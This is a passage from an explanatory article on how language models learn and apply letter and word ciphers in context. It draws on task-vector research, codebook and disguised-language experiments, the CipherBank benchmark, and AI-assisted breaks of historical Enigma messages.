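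A model might compress the pairs into one internal summary and use that instead of returning to the pairs for every letter. Such a summary works well for some tasks. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave models demonstrations such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by an unrelated word and an arrow. They saved the vector at the final arrow from a middle layer, then inserted it at the arrow in a prompt that contained only a new word and an arrow. The model kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy it had with demonstrations, compared with 10% to 20% without the vector.

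Hendel and colleagues call this a task vector. Their tasks included capitalizing letters, translating words and naming capital cities, all of which the models could have learned in pretraining. For these tasks, the vector only has to indicate which one to do. For an arbitrary cipher, which the model doesn't already know, the vector would have to convey the cipher table itself.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a limit on what one vector can convey, which they tested on "bijection tasks". In mathematics, a bijection is any one-to-one matching, which includes every substitution table, but Dong and colleagues use "bijection task" only for a mapping combined with its inverse. In their example, "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", the model has to switch each letter to the opposite case. With the four-letter cipher, "a → t, q → b, c → e, m →"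 would be such a task. Rot13 is also one, because a becomes n and n becomes a.

Their argument starts from a simplified transformer. Write each input as a vector x and its answer as a vector y. From the pairs in the prompt, the model in effect builds a matrix

W = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + ... + yₙxₙᵀ

up to a scaling factor, and answers a new input x with Wx. If the input vectors are perpendicular, each input picks out its own term, so W works as a lookup table.

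Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration that blends all the others. If p is the blended input and r is the blended answer, the matrix becomes W = rpᵀ, which has rank one. Then Wx = r(p·x), and because p·x is a number, every input gives a multiple of the same vector r.

A rank-one matrix therefore can't take x to y and y back to x unless y is x or −x. If y = Wx and x = Wy, then x and y are both multiples of r, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1.

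Real language models are more complex than this, so Dong and colleagues tested Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. The table shows its accuracy with the demonstrations in the prompt and with a task vector in their place.

| Task | One way, prompt | One way, vector | Both ways, prompt | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
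| Present tense to gerund | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Present tense to past | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

The uppercase task gives the clearest result. With the vector, the model could still produce the right letter but couldn't select the right case. The other rows are harder to interpret because the two-way tasks were also harder with the demonstrations in the prompt. Two exceptions fit the theory. With the vector, the model scored 98% on copying letters, which corresponds to c = 1, and 73% on antonyms, which the researchers match with c = −1.

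An arbitrary cipher table should be difficult to apply with a single vector, even when mapping in only one direction. In the simplified model, a→t and b→q require answers that point in different directions, but a rank-one matrix gives only multiples of one vector. Llama-7B could capitalize letters with a task vector because it had already learned how, but that wouldn't help with a random table. A vector of several thousand numbers has ample room for an 88-bit key, but the later layers would need a way to read 26 separate entries out of it. Dong and colleagues didn't test random tables, but their result implies that a model has to keep looking up the individual pairs as it decodes.

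Their attempt to improve the method supports the same conclusion. With a task vector, Llama-13B scored 51% on two-way tasks without demonstrations and 70% with four. Inserting a separate vector at every arrow raised that to 73%. Newer methods don't rely on one fixed vector either. In *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026) calculate a different vector for each input by multiplying the model's internal state by a matrix. That matrix can have a rank above one, so the argument above doesn't rule out that it could store a table. But they tested the method only on classification and regression, where a model chooses a label or predicts a number.

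A summary of the task may still help a model recognize that it should decode. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes attention heads that follow patterns among abstract variables instead of particular tokens. Their output resembles a task summary. Such heads could carry the instruction to replace each letter with its partner, while induction heads find the partner. No one has yet shown that a language model decodes a cipher this way.

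### Letters hidden inside tokens

The lookup described so far needs every letter to be a separate token. Korrapati and colleagues arranged this with their 26-letter vocabulary, but commercial models have tokens of varying length. Suppose a model reads "bad" as one token, "qtm" as "q" and "tm", and "mtq" as "mt" and "q". A head that searches for an earlier "mt" token finds nothing, even though m and t both appear in "qtm". There is also no separate d to copy, because the d is inside "bad". The model first has to work out the letters in each token and then match them by position.

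GPT-4's near-perfect spelling of common words, described earlier, shows that a large model can do the first part. Smaller models vary widely. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of single tokens correctly and Amber-6.7B 59%. Every model tested got the first letter right more than 94% of the time, but accuracy fell for later letters. A model applying a cipher is therefore most likely to make a mistake at the end of a long plaintext word.

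A model that can spell a word may still fail to pick out a letter by its position. *CharBench* (2025) tested a range of open and commercial models on letter-level tasks, and average accuracy on some tasks was as low as 32.3%. On tasks that involved a letter's position, models did worse when the letter was inside a longer token. Errors in counting letters had little to do with token boundaries and depended more on the length of the word and the number of letters to count. Matching plaintext to ciphertext depends on position, so longer tokens are likely to make it harder.

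Models do better when the text is already split into characters. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on Chinese text given one character at a time instead of in its usual tokens. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 77.8 to 74.2, and its score on math problems from 78.8 to 76.8. This suggests that the main difficulty is getting letters out of longer tokens. Models that read individual characters or bytes avoid this difficulty, but they have to process much longer sequences. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) proposes a remedy that needs less computation, which is to keep the usual tokens and add information about their spelling to the vectors that represent them.

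## What language models learn from ciphered examples

Unlike Korrapati and colleagues' small model, general-purpose language models get little training on ciphers. In experiments, they can still learn something from ciphered examples, but the effect is often small, and adding more examples helps much less than one might expect.

### Consistent and inconsistent swaps

Fang and colleagues hid a codebook inside ordinary tasks. In one, the model decides whether an Amazon review is positive or negative. The prompt contains several reviews with their correct labels, followed by a new review with no label. The researchers replaced many of the words in all the reviews but left the labels in plain English, and the model never saw the original text.

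Each prompt has two versions. The consistent version gives every swapped word one fixed substitute, so "love" might become "today" wherever it occurs. The inconsistent version swaps the same words but uses a new random substitute each time, so "love" might become "today" in one review and "apple" in the next.

A model can often give the right label without learning any cipher. It can recognize from the labels that the task is to judge opinions, which is task retrieval, and it can use unciphered words that hint at the opinion. Both versions allow this equally, but only the consistent one contains a mapping to learn, so if a model does better on it, the difference measures task learning.

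Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on consistent prompts rose from 67.8% with 5 demonstrations to 82.6% with 50, a gain of 14.8 points. Its accuracy also rose on inconsistent prompts, from 63.1% to 72.5%, even though they contain no cipher to learn. So 9.4 of the 14.8 points could have come from learning the task and its format rather than the cipher.

Models handle common words better than rare ones, so to keep the swaps from distorting the results, the researchers sorted the vocabulary into ten groups by frequency in Wikipedia and swapped words only within a group. They left punctuation and spacing unchanged. They also adjusted how much of the vocabulary to swap, because a few swaps leave the text readable and too many leave the model too little intact text to use. On the Amazon reviews, the difference between the two versions was largest when the cipher covered 40% to 60% of the vocabulary.

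When the cipher swaps 60% of Llama's 128,000 tokens, or roughly 77,000, 50 random reviews would include only a small part of it. Fang and colleagues therefore picked demonstrations that contained the swapped words from the review the model had to label. Random demonstrations gave similar but noisier results.

The comparison doesn't show exactly what the model learned. It may have learned that "today" means "love", or only that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive. The second is still learned from the prompt, and it is enough to label a review, but it wouldn't let the model translate the review back into English, let alone write a new one in the cipher.

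### The effect of more demonstrations

The table shows how many percentage points better Llama 3.1 8B did with consistent swaps than with inconsistent ones. SST-2 consists of film reviews. HellaSwag asks which of four endings best continues a passage, and WinoGrande asks which of two nouns fits a blank.

| Task (share of vocabulary swapped) | 5 examples | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
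| Amazon reviews (60%) | 4.7 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 10.1 |
| SST-2 (50%) | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| HellaSwag (30%) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande (10%) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

On Amazon reviews, the gap more than doubled as the number of demonstrations rose from 5 to 50, probably in part because more demonstrations reveal more of the key. If a review contains 20 swapped words, the selection method guarantees that 5 demonstrations cover at least 5 of them, while 20 demonstrations can cover them all.

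On HellaSwag, the gap fell from 2.5 points to 0.8, and the last two figures are too small to be statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B never scored above 34.2% on the ciphered version, where guessing would score 25%. It could barely do the task, so anything it learned about the cipher probably couldn't change its answers much. Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, did much better. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 52.8% with inconsistent swaps and 62.3% with consistent ones, the largest gap for any of the four small models on any task with that many demonstrations. Fang and colleagues also suspected that HellaSwag and WinoGrande were too complex, so they tried swapping only nouns. This narrowed the gap on HellaSwag but widened it on WinoGrande, so it didn't settle whether complexity was the problem.

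The benefit of consistent swaps showed no clear trend with model size. With 50 demonstrations on Amazon reviews, Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.7 points higher with consistent swaps than with inconsistent ones, compared with 10.1 points higher for the 8B model. The 70B model had less room to improve, since it already scored 82.0% with inconsistent swaps, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Consistency also eliminated a smaller share of its errors, 21% compared with 37% for the 8B model. On film reviews, however, consistency eliminated 23% of the 70B model's errors and only 16% of the 8B model's.

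Fang and colleagues also looked for signs of the cipher inside Llama 3.1 8B using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate vectors into predictions of the next token. They assigned a substitute to each of 30 common words and built prompts from reviews containing those words. Just before each swap, they checked whether the model ranked the original word or its substitute higher. The original ranked higher at first, but the substitute ranked higher after several occurrences. This shift did not occur when the swaps were inconsistent.

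This is what one would expect if the model had learned which word now stands for "love". But the consistent prompts also repeat the same substitute up to 15 times, and the model may simply assign a higher probability to a word that has appeared often. The inconsistent prompts lack that repetition, so comparing the two doesn't rule out this explanation. Fang and colleagues call the evidence promising but weak.

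All of these models date from 2024, most have 7 to 9 billion weights, and they had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Even these models learned from an arbitrary substitution they had never seen, which is good evidence that a general-purpose model can do so. The experiments can't show how much a current model would learn, and two sizes of Llama are too few to predict what happens at larger scales.

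### Why extra examples stop helping

Studies of other tasks have used far more than 50 demonstrations. In *MachineLearningLM*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models rows of data labeled by category and asked them to categorize new rows. They removed the column names so that the models couldn't use background knowledge about, say, bank customers, and had to find the rule in the examples, as with an arbitrary cipher. The table gives average accuracy across the datasets. A random forest is a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees.

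| Method | 8 examples | 64 examples | 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 57.0% | 59.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.8% | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with extra training | 58.4% | 70.0% | 75.3% |
| Random forest | 59.1% | 71.4% | 77.7% |

The random forest improved by 18.6 points, so the additional examples contained useful information. GPT-5 mini improved by only 4.7 points and o3-mini by 1.8. In terms of Chlon and Huang's equation, both models had a large loss in use.

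The extra training reduced that loss. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA on about three million artificial tables, none of which came from the test data. The model then gained 16.9 points as the number of examples rose from 8 to 512, with no further change to its weights. The training had taught it a general method for learning from tables, much as training taught ALICE a method for finding keys. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) similarly reports that rewarding models for good translations made them better at using language notes in the prompt, even for languages not in the training.

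Extra examples can also fail to help because they repeat what earlier ones showed. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, had Llama 3.1 8B sort messages from bank customers into 77 types. Accuracy stopped improving at about 50 to 70 examples of each type, roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total. The researchers suggest that by then most new examples were redundant. When they selected the examples most similar to the message being sorted, a small number worked very well, but accuracy declined as they added more. Randomly chosen examples were more varied and worked better in large numbers.

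Examples of a letter cipher become redundant much sooner than examples of a codebook. A few dozen random examples leave much of a codebook's key unseen, so a model that stops improving at that point has probably reached a limit in its ability to use examples.

If the examples leave out part of the key, however, a model can't recover it by making better use of them. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes this case mathematically and finds that additional reasoning steps help less and less, so adding examples works better.

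Long prompts can also reduce accuracy. Upasani and colleagues suggest that examples compete for attention, which fits the attention formula described earlier. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that accuracy first rose as prompts grew longer, then fell below its level with no examples.

Translation clearly shows both the plateau and the decline. In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) filled the prompts of two small models with up to a million tokens of material in Javanese or Sundanese, two Indonesian languages. Translation quality stopped improving after about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens. It dropped once the material took up more than about half the context window, in some cases to below its level with no examples.

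The researchers also tried instructions and answers written entirely in Javanese or Sundanese, which helped about as much as at least one of the two sets of sentences paired with translations. Text without translations gives little direct information about which English word matches which Javanese one, so this result suggests that the examples mainly activated knowledge the models already had, which they would lack for an arbitrary cipher.

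### Summaries and worked examples

If a task depends on a few rules, a summary can replace most of the examples. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on eight reasoning tasks, chosen because many examples helped. The model averaged 87.1% with 8 examples and 91.0% with 100 or 150. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 condense the larger set into a page of advice. With that page and two examples, it scored 90.0%, using about 2,000 tokens instead of 42,000.

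For a letter cipher, the ideal summary is the key. A model that has the key doesn't need to infer the letter pairs again for every message, but it still has to apply them correctly.

The summary worked badly on one task, which asked who a pronoun referred to and required "ambiguous" if logic didn't determine the answer. GPT-4.1 kept using common sense to pick a person. When the researchers rewrote the summary to forbid this, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. They speculate that models find it hard to infer rules that go against common sense. If so, word ciphers should be especially difficult, because a model that reads "today" as "love" has to ignore what "today" normally means.

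Demonstrations can also include the steps that lead to each answer. For a cipher, that would mean showing each letter's replacement as well as the finished message. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to 128 worked solutions to math problems and detective stories. As the number of examples grew, non-reasoning models became unstable and often did worse, while reasoning models mostly improved. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66% with 16 examples to 73% with 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning.

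To test whether the models were learning from the solutions, the researchers kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. This made almost no difference with 16 examples, but with 128 it cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%. Chung and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from the examples. The drop supports that conclusion, but only as a small part of the explanation for why more examples help. Even with the wrong solutions, Qwen3-8B gained 8.1 points between 16 and 128 examples, compared with 9.4 points with the right ones.

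A newer model, GPT-5.2, gained nothing from the additional geometry examples, scoring 76.0% with 16 and 75.8% with 128, but it improved from 80.5% to 85.7% on the detective stories. The order of the examples sometimes mattered more than their number. GPT-5.2 scored 81.2% when the researchers arranged the 16 geometry examples so that each led smoothly to the next.

### Ten disguised languages

A model can label a ciphered review with one word of plain English. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) gave models the much harder task of translating whole passages to and from disguised languages. They disguised German, Turkish, French, Spanish, Telugu, Hindi, Marathi, Vietnamese, Czech and Polish by replacing vowels with other vowels and consonants with other consonants, so that the result still looked like a language. The Spanish sentence "Esta es una frase de ejemplo" became "Okjí ok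 áfí plíko yo osoñztó".

The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that the ciphered Spanish was Serra, a newly discovered Romance language. They wanted to study how models learn languages absent from their training data. Real languages of that kind have few speakers who can check the results, but the researchers could convert Serra back into Spanish and grade it with the usual tools.

The fullest prompts contained the following:

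- dictionary meanings for the words in the passage, including entries for their basic forms
- three example passages with translations, chosen because they resembled the new passage
- grammatical details for each word, such as its tense or number
- a short description of the language's grammar, mainly its word order

A language model graded the translations by listing their errors. A minor error carried a penalty of 5 points, a major one 10 and a critical one 25. The total penalty was capped at 25 points per passage, so one critical error gave the worst possible score. Of the translations into English, 11.9% scored better than that, compared with 1% of those into the disguised languages.

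That scale is harsh and can't distinguish a rough but partly useful translation from nonsense. Reading looks better on another measure, which counts the short strings of letters that a translation shares with a correct one. On five of the languages, GPT-5.1 averaged 26 when it translated into English from the disguised text alone, 42 when it had all the materials, and 61 on the undisguised languages, so the materials closed a little under half of the gap. The researchers, who between them knew the languages they reviewed, still judged the translations in both directions too poor for practical use.

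GPT-5.1 is also much larger and newer than the models Fang and colleagues tested. When Bafna and colleagues gave the same materials to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, those models' reading improved much less.

### Why writing is harder than reading

To read Serra, a model can look up the words and arrange their meanings into a sensible English sentence, using its knowledge of English to fill in what the notes leave out. To write Serra, it has to choose the right endings, word order and expressions in a language it knows only from the notes. When asked to translate "I hear nobody ask" into disguised Turkish, GPT-5.1 produced the equivalent of "I no one ask hear", with the verbs in their dictionary forms.

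Models have trouble with word endings even in very simple languages. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) describes tests with artificial languages, which let researchers change one feature at a time. Models did best when neither language marked person and number. They did worst when translating from a language without these markings into one with them, because the model has to add details that no single source word supplies.

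The same imbalance appears in real languages with little training data. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (2026) reports that four models translated from Romansh, a language spoken in Switzerland, better than into it. It offers three possible explanations. Knowledge of related languages may help more with understanding than with writing. Romansh has several varieties, so a model may write in the wrong one. And text in rare languages tends to split into more tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The last explanation would apply to most ciphertext too, even if the underlying language is English.

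Better dictionaries helped GPT-5.1 mainly with reading. The original word lists often lacked the exact form that appeared in a passage, so Bafna and colleagues replaced them with Google Translate's output for each word, which covered nearly everything. Scores for translating disguised German into English rose by more than 10 points on one measure of meaning. GPT-5.1 translated a disguised Turkish phrase as "To me, fortune, proclaim it!" with the original list and, correctly, as "Wish me luck!" with the fuller one. Its writing remained poor because the dictionary did not supply the missing endings and word order.

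Translating through a related language, rather than directly from English, helped more with writing. The researchers first translated the English into ordinary Marathi, which has similar grammar to Hindi, and then gave GPT-5.1 the Marathi text with word meanings and examples that linked Marathi to the disguised Hindi. They did the same with French and Spanish. The scores rose only slightly, but word order was better than with direct translation in all three languages where the researchers compared it.

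Translating through Spanish also avoided some errors of meaning. When GPT-5.1 translated directly into disguised French, it took the "hike" in "hike prices" to mean a walk. The Spanish version used a verb for "increase", which could be translated word for word. But translating through Spanish could also introduce errors. Spanish often omits the subject of a sentence, and GPT-5.1 then left out "he" in French, where the subject is required.

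### Answering questions in a disguised language

Bafna and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 three tasks other than translation: answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether one statement follows from another, and choosing the right ending for a story. The model had to return only the number of its answer, so it never had to write in the disguised language. It was still far less accurate than on the undisguised versions.

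Example questions with answers helped, but the grammar notes didn't. GPT-5.1 did best when it first used the materials to translate the question into English and then answered the English version. It had the same information about the language when it answered without translating first, so a model may fail to use what it knows about a cipher when it has to decode and solve a problem at the same time.

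### Learning a language without the key

The researchers made the disguised languages by applying letter ciphers to languages that GPT-5.1 knew well. If the model had found the key, it could have recovered the original Spanish or Hindi and translated that. The researchers withheld the key to study language learning, and they checked that GPT-5.1 couldn't find it.

Researchers gave a language model 150 enciphered passages in five languages and asked it to guess the language, identify the type of cipher, decipher the text and then translate it. The model usually mistook enciphered Hindi, French, Turkish and Telugu for English. Its deciphered text was close to random, and when the researchers removed the word meanings and examples, its translations were unrelated to the passages.

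By Shannon's reasoning, a paragraph of ciphertext usually contains enough information to determine most of the key, so GPT-5.1 was probably limited by its ability to use that information. The result doesn't show that language models can't solve such ciphers. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that a model might succeed with suitable training, more text or better instructions, and they did not test how much step-by-step reasoning would help.

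It also doesn't show how well a model would write if it had the letter table. A model that has to write Serra from a dictionary and a few notes must work out the grammar as it goes. With the table, it could draft the message in Spanish, which it can already write, and then replace the letters one by one.

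## Solving a cipher by written reasoning and by programs

A lookup can only translate letters that the examples have already paired. If a prompt contains "cab → fde", it shows what c, a and b become but not what z becomes. A model that writes out its reasoning can guess from c→f that every letter moves three places along the alphabet, then check the guess against the other two letters. Both fit, which would happen only once in 600 times if the letters were paired at random. So the guess is probably right, and z would become c.

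A third way to learn a cipher, besides direct lookup and weight updates, is for the model to propose a rule, test it on the evidence it has, and apply it letter by letter, in writing or by running a program. An arbitrary table such as a→t, b→q has no simple rule, but a model can still write the table out and consult it at every step.

### OpenAI's averaging cipher

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, includes a worked case. The prompt gave "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" as the ciphertext of "Think step by step" and asked for the meaning of a longer message. GPT-4o split the new ciphertext into words and then asked for more information about the rule. An early version of o1, o1-preview, solved it in four steps:

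1. It noticed that every ciphertext word was twice as long as its plaintext word, so two letters probably stood for one.
2. It numbered the letters from a = 1 to z = 26 and looked for a way to get from "oy" (15 and 25) to t (20). Adding gave 40, or 14 after wrapping round the alphabet, and subtracting gave 10. Averaging gave 20.
3. It tested averaging on the other 14 letters of the example, and all of them fit.
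4. It averaged the pairs in the new message and got "There are three R's in strawberry".

Direct lookup would have failed here because many pairs of letters have the same average. The word "step", for instance, occurs twice in the example, once as "rtqwainr" and once as "mynzbhhx". Only 8 of the 27 pairs in the new message appear in the example, and looking those up gives "T·E·· ··· ···EE ·· ·· ST···B···Y".

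Writing the steps down also helped with letters hidden inside tokens. Early on, o1-preview copied out the ciphertext with a space between letters, which probably gave each letter its own token. It still miscounted the last word as 22 letters and expected an 11-letter answer, but kept ending up with a single z left over. It found the mistake only when it numbered the letters and got to 20. A model that had to answer immediately could not have corrected this mistake.

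The written steps also serve as memory. Once the text contains "15 + 25 = 40", the model can retrieve that result through attention instead of computing everything in one pass through its layers.

OpenAI chose this example to advertise its model, so it proves that o1-preview could solve such a cipher but gives no idea how often.

### CipherBank

In April 2025, Li, Pei and colleagues published a larger test, *CipherBank*. They enciphered 262 passages of invented private data, such as passport details and bank records, with each of nine ciphers, which made 2,358 problems. Each prompt contained three passages with their ciphertexts, followed by a new ciphertext to decode. An answer counted only if every character was right.

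The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 18 models. Both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models.

| Cipher | What it does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot13 | Shifts letters by 13 | 83.2 | 59.9 | 73.3 | 38.2 |
| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet, so a becomes z | 75.2 | 79.0 | 58.8 | 3.1 |
| Polybius | Gives each letter's position in a grid | 72.9 | 79.4 | 44.3 | 0.4 |
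| Vigenère | Cycles through shifts set by a keyword | 1.9 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reverse | Writes the text backwards | 63.9 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 25.2 |
| SwapPairs | Swaps neighboring characters | 6.9 | 32.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| DualAvgCode | Replaces a letter with two that average to it | 5.0 | 50.4 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| ParityShift | Changes letters according to whether their code is odd or even | 58.2 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 1.1 |
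| WordShift | Rotates the letters within each word | 39.1 | 29.9 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Average | | 45.1 | 40.6 | 25.9 | 8.8 |

DualAvgCode is modeled on OpenAI's demonstration. With three examples instead of one, o1 solved it about half the time. No model without reasoning training got above 5%, which suggests that such training can help a lot with an unfamiliar rule. But the other three reasoning models in the study scored below 3% on the same cipher, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary chat model, had the highest overall score.

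The prompts contained more than enough information to work out the Vigenère key. The passages averaged 134 characters, so three of them would reveal every shift of an ordinary keyword several times over. A person could subtract each plaintext letter from its ciphertext letter and see the shifts repeat. Yet even o1, the best model on this cipher, failed more than 92% of the time, so nearly all of the failure was loss in use.

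Li and colleagues also classified the errors of the three best chat models and the three best reasoning models. The chat models more often dropped letters, added letters or rearranged sentences, as if producing fluent text took priority over following the cipher. The reasoning models more often reached a wrong conclusion about the rule, and many of these failures were on the easier ciphers. The researchers suggest that the models overanalyzed simple problems, which could explain why o1 did so much worse at reading text backwards than at averaging pairs of letters. Both kinds of model often got names wrong, as one would expect if they were partly guessing, because names are harder to guess from context than ordinary words.

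The models in this study all date from early 2025 or before, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Telling the model which cipher it is

Li and colleagues added an explanation of the cipher to the prompt so that they could tell whether the model had failed to find the rule or failed to apply it. The model still had to work out the key, if the cipher had one, and decode the text.

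With the explanation, DeepSeek-R1 gained 31.8 points, more than its average score without it, and o1-mini gained 14.5, so finding the rule was evidently a large part of their difficulty. Claude gained only 5.3 points and a Gemini model 2.0. Li and colleagues conclude that chat models rely on surface patterns while reasoning models can follow a procedure once they have it. That may be true, but Claude also had less to gain on ciphers like rot13, which it could already recognize. The ciphers it nearly always failed are better evidence, because it had room to improve on them and knowing the rule can't have helped much on average.

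DeepSeek-R1's main weakness, at least on these ciphers, was inferring the rules, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could infer rules well but applied them badly.

Examples help less when a model has already learned the cipher. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025) tested models on ciphertext with no examples and no key. Claude 3.5 Sonnet perfectly decoded 98% of texts in a Caesar cipher with a shift of 3, 96% in Morse code and 92% in Atbash. It decoded 1% in a Vigenère cipher and none in Playfair, which enciphers letters in pairs. The researchers conclude that models can decode only methods that appeared in their pretraining data.

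That is too strong as a general claim, since o1 solved half of the DualAvgCode problems, and their experiment limited output to 1,536 tokens, including any written steps. The longer texts had about 300 characters, which left only about five tokens per character, hardly enough to write down a letter, its shift and the result.

Their hardest tests included two modern ciphers, AES and RSA, and all the models failed on both. We can't judge the models by their failure on AES, the standard method for encrypting data, because the key was a random 128-bit number and nobody knows a practical way to find one. The RSA test was much easier. RSA depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, but the number here was only 3,233 (53 × 61), which a short program could have factored instantly.

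### How errors compound

Claude decoded 83.2% of Li and colleagues' rot13 texts perfectly. Suppose it had the same chance of an error at every character, independently of the others. With texts of 134 characters, its accuracy per character would be

0.832^(1/134) ≈ 0.9986

or about 99.86%. One mistake in roughly 730 characters would be enough to spoil one text in six. At the same rate, it would get only about 25% of 1,000-character texts entirely right. To get 90% of them right, it would need to make no more than about one mistake in 9,500 characters.

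A model can fail an exact-match test while producing text that a person could easily read. With a shift of 3, GPT-4o mini decoded only 41% of Maskey and colleagues' texts perfectly, but its answers averaged 86% on a measure of how closely they matched the plaintext letter by letter.

The independence assumption is wrong, though it helps show why long texts are hard. Li and colleagues compared short passages, averaging 70 characters, with long ones, averaging 182. Claude's scores imply that, with a constant error rate for each cipher, its average accuracy would have been about 21 points lower on the long passages, but it was only 0.9 points lower. For o1, the same calculation gives a drop of about 26 points, and the actual drop was 13.

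One reason is that a single error can affect many letters. A model that settles on the wrong rule gets almost every letter wrong, whether the text has 70 letters or 182. If a model skips one letter while undoing SwapPairs, it pairs every later letter with the wrong neighbor.

Li and colleagues found that models often decoded part of a text and guessed the rest from its meaning, sometimes writing a synonym of the correct word. This guessing also means that letter errors are not independent, because one guess gets several uncertain letters right or wrong together.

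To test how much the models relied on guessing, the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable passages. The rule for decoding a letter stayed the same, but Claude's score fell from 59.2% to 25.1% and o1-mini's from 24.3% to 5.8%. The noise may also have split the text into less familiar tokens, which would make spelling harder, so guessing may not account for the whole drop.

### Why programs help

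A program that shifts letters by 12 handles the thousandth letter the same way as the first. If it works on a few varied examples, it will probably work on a text of any length, and any mistake in it is usually obvious from the output. This probably explains why GPT-4's programs did better than GPT-4 itself in Cheng and colleagues' tests.

Programs can also search large numbers of keys. A reasoning model could test all 25 shifts of a Caesar cipher in writing, but testing a million keys that way would take far more text than fits in any context window. A program can test them in seconds or minutes. The model still has to choose what to search for and recognize a correct answer.

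### An Enigma message from 1941

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used this approach to break a German army message that people had tried and failed to break since 2005. *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026) gives the details. Weierud runs Crypto Cellar Research, a website that publishes unbroken messages from Enigma, the main German cipher machine of the Second World War.

An Enigma machine passes each letter through a plugboard, which swaps some pairs of letters, and through a set of rotating wheels. At least one wheel turns with every keypress, so the substitution table changes from letter to letter. The army version used three wheels chosen from five, usually with ten pairs of letters swapped on the plugboard. Multiplying the wheel orders, starting positions and plugboard settings gives

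60 × 17,576 × (1.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰

possible keys, or about 67 bits, before counting a further adjustment to the wheels called the ring setting. The message has 82 letters. If military German is about as redundant as English, that is more than enough to determine the key by Shannon's reasoning. The difficulty is finding it, since testing 1.6 × 10²⁰ keys at a billion per second would take about 5,000 years.

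A user named Carter Leffer asked GPT-6 Astra to try to break any of the messages on the website. It picked this one and suspected it was connected to another message from the same day, which a human codebreaker had solved in 2017. After trying many approaches, it guessed that the plaintext contained the place name "Rosenow" twice in a row. Codebreakers call a guessed piece of plaintext a crib.

A crib makes the search far smaller. Enigma never turns a letter into itself, so the crib can't be in any position where one of its letters lines up with the same letter in the ciphertext. For each remaining position, a program can test the 60 × 17,576 combinations of wheels and starting positions, a little over a million. For each combination, it assumes that the plugboard connects two particular letters and works out which other connections the crib then requires. If those connections contradict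 each other, for example by pairing one letter with two others, the assumption is wrong. If every assumption fails, the program can rule out that combination without trying the 1.5 × 10¹⁴ plugboard settings separately.

British codebreakers built machines called Bombes to run this kind of test during the war. GPT-6 Astra wrote a software version in Python and C++, along with an Enigma simulator, and found the key, which Weierud confirmed. The wheel order differed from the other known keys for that day, the published ciphertext contained copying errors, and the slowest wheel had turned partway through the message, which is rare and makes a break harder. Weierud estimates that the two days' work would have taken a human researcher weeks or months.

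He says the model did this entirely on its own, and Leffer's instruction does seem to have been very general. But the model also benefited from earlier human work, because the solved message had already been published and had almost the same plaintext, including the sender's name, which made it an excellent source of cribs. The model still had to see the connection, write the programs and find a key that nobody had published.

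Another break followed within days. In a comment on a blog post by the security expert Bruce Schneier, *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), Weierud reported that someone had used Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, to solve a 63-letter message from July 31, 1941. The crib was a signature that appears in many other messages.

### Other historical ciphers

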